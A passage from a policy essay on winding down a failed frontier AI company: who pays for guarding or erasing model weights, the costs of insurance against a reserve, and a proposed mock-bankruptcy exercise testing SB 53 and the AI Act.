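Staff and business partners can also force a board to reverse a decision it had the formal power to make. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, Microsoft offered to hire him and his colleagues, nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. That dispute was over who ran the company, but a board that ordered a closure might meet the same resistance.

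### Who could pay

Shareholders should lose their money first, but their investment may already be gone, and limited liability normally prevents creditors from claiming more from them. Someone else therefore has to pay for an orderly wind-down.

| Who pays | What they could cover | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Losses up to what they invested | Little may be left when the company fails |
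| Customers | Their own backups, and higher prices during the move | Small customers may be unable to pay |
| Insurers | The limited cost of moving users or closing safely | Many companies may fail at once |
| A prepaid fund | Guarding or erasing weights, and an orderly exit | The weakest companies are least able to pay in |
| Taxpayers | Essential services that nobody else will fund | Lenders may take more risks if they expect it |

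Insurance can be cheaper than a reserve. The triage supplier's $700,000 reserve would cost it $70,000 a year. If the supplier has a 4% chance of failing each year, claims would average $28,000 a year. An insurer that adds 50% for expenses and profit would charge $42,000. The reserve becomes cheaper once the annual chance of failure exceeds about 6.7%.

The insurer would struggle in a crash. With 200 such suppliers as clients, it collects $8.4 million a year in premiums and expects to pay out $5.6 million for eight failures. If 30% of them fail in one year, it owes $42 million, or five years of premiums. Insurers are even less suited to covering the harm a dangerous model might do. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that Anthropic expects insurers might lack both the expertise and the money to cover such losses.

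Guarding the weights is the cheapest part of the problem for a frontier laboratory. The earlier estimate of $20 million for ten years' custody is about $1 for every $45,000 that Anthropic has committed to spend. Even if the estimate is ten times too low, a law could reasonably require the money in advance, as with the decommissioning of a nuclear reactor. Keeping essential services running costs far more. Customers should make their own preparations to keep those services running where they can, and the state should lend only to cover the rest.

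### A mock bankruptcy

Federal courts in the United States do not answer hypothetical questions, so they will not rule on these gaps until a real company fails. California's attorney general can issue a formal opinion at a state legislator's request, so a legislator could ask now whether someone who buys a frontier model's weights becomes a developer under SB 53. The European Commission could settle the same question for the AI Act in its guidance.

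A mock bankruptcy would test the rules together. An invented laboratory files on a Friday evening, with its weights at three cloud companies in two countries and payroll due on Monday. A retired bankruptcy judge presides, and experienced lawyers play the trustee, the lenders, the cloud companies and the regulators. Using only current law, they have to answer five questions by Sunday night:

1. Who must guard the weights tonight, and with what money?
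2. Can the trustee sell them to a company that somebody formed yesterday, as happened with Character.AI's opening bidder?
3. If an engineer has taken a copy, who has to report it, and to whom?
4. Who can order the deletion of every copy, including those abroad?
5. Who is responsible for any copies left after the company dissolves?

The rules pass if, for each question, the participants can name a person who has the duty, the legal power and the money to act. Based on the reading given here, the rules would probably fail the fifth question and do poorly on the second.

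One group of lawyers might be unusually confident, so ten groups should work on the same case separately. If all ten gave the same answer to a question, the organizers could be 95% confident that at least 74% of similar groups would agree with it. If the groups disagreed, a trustee with one weekend to decide could not rely on the law to settle the matter.
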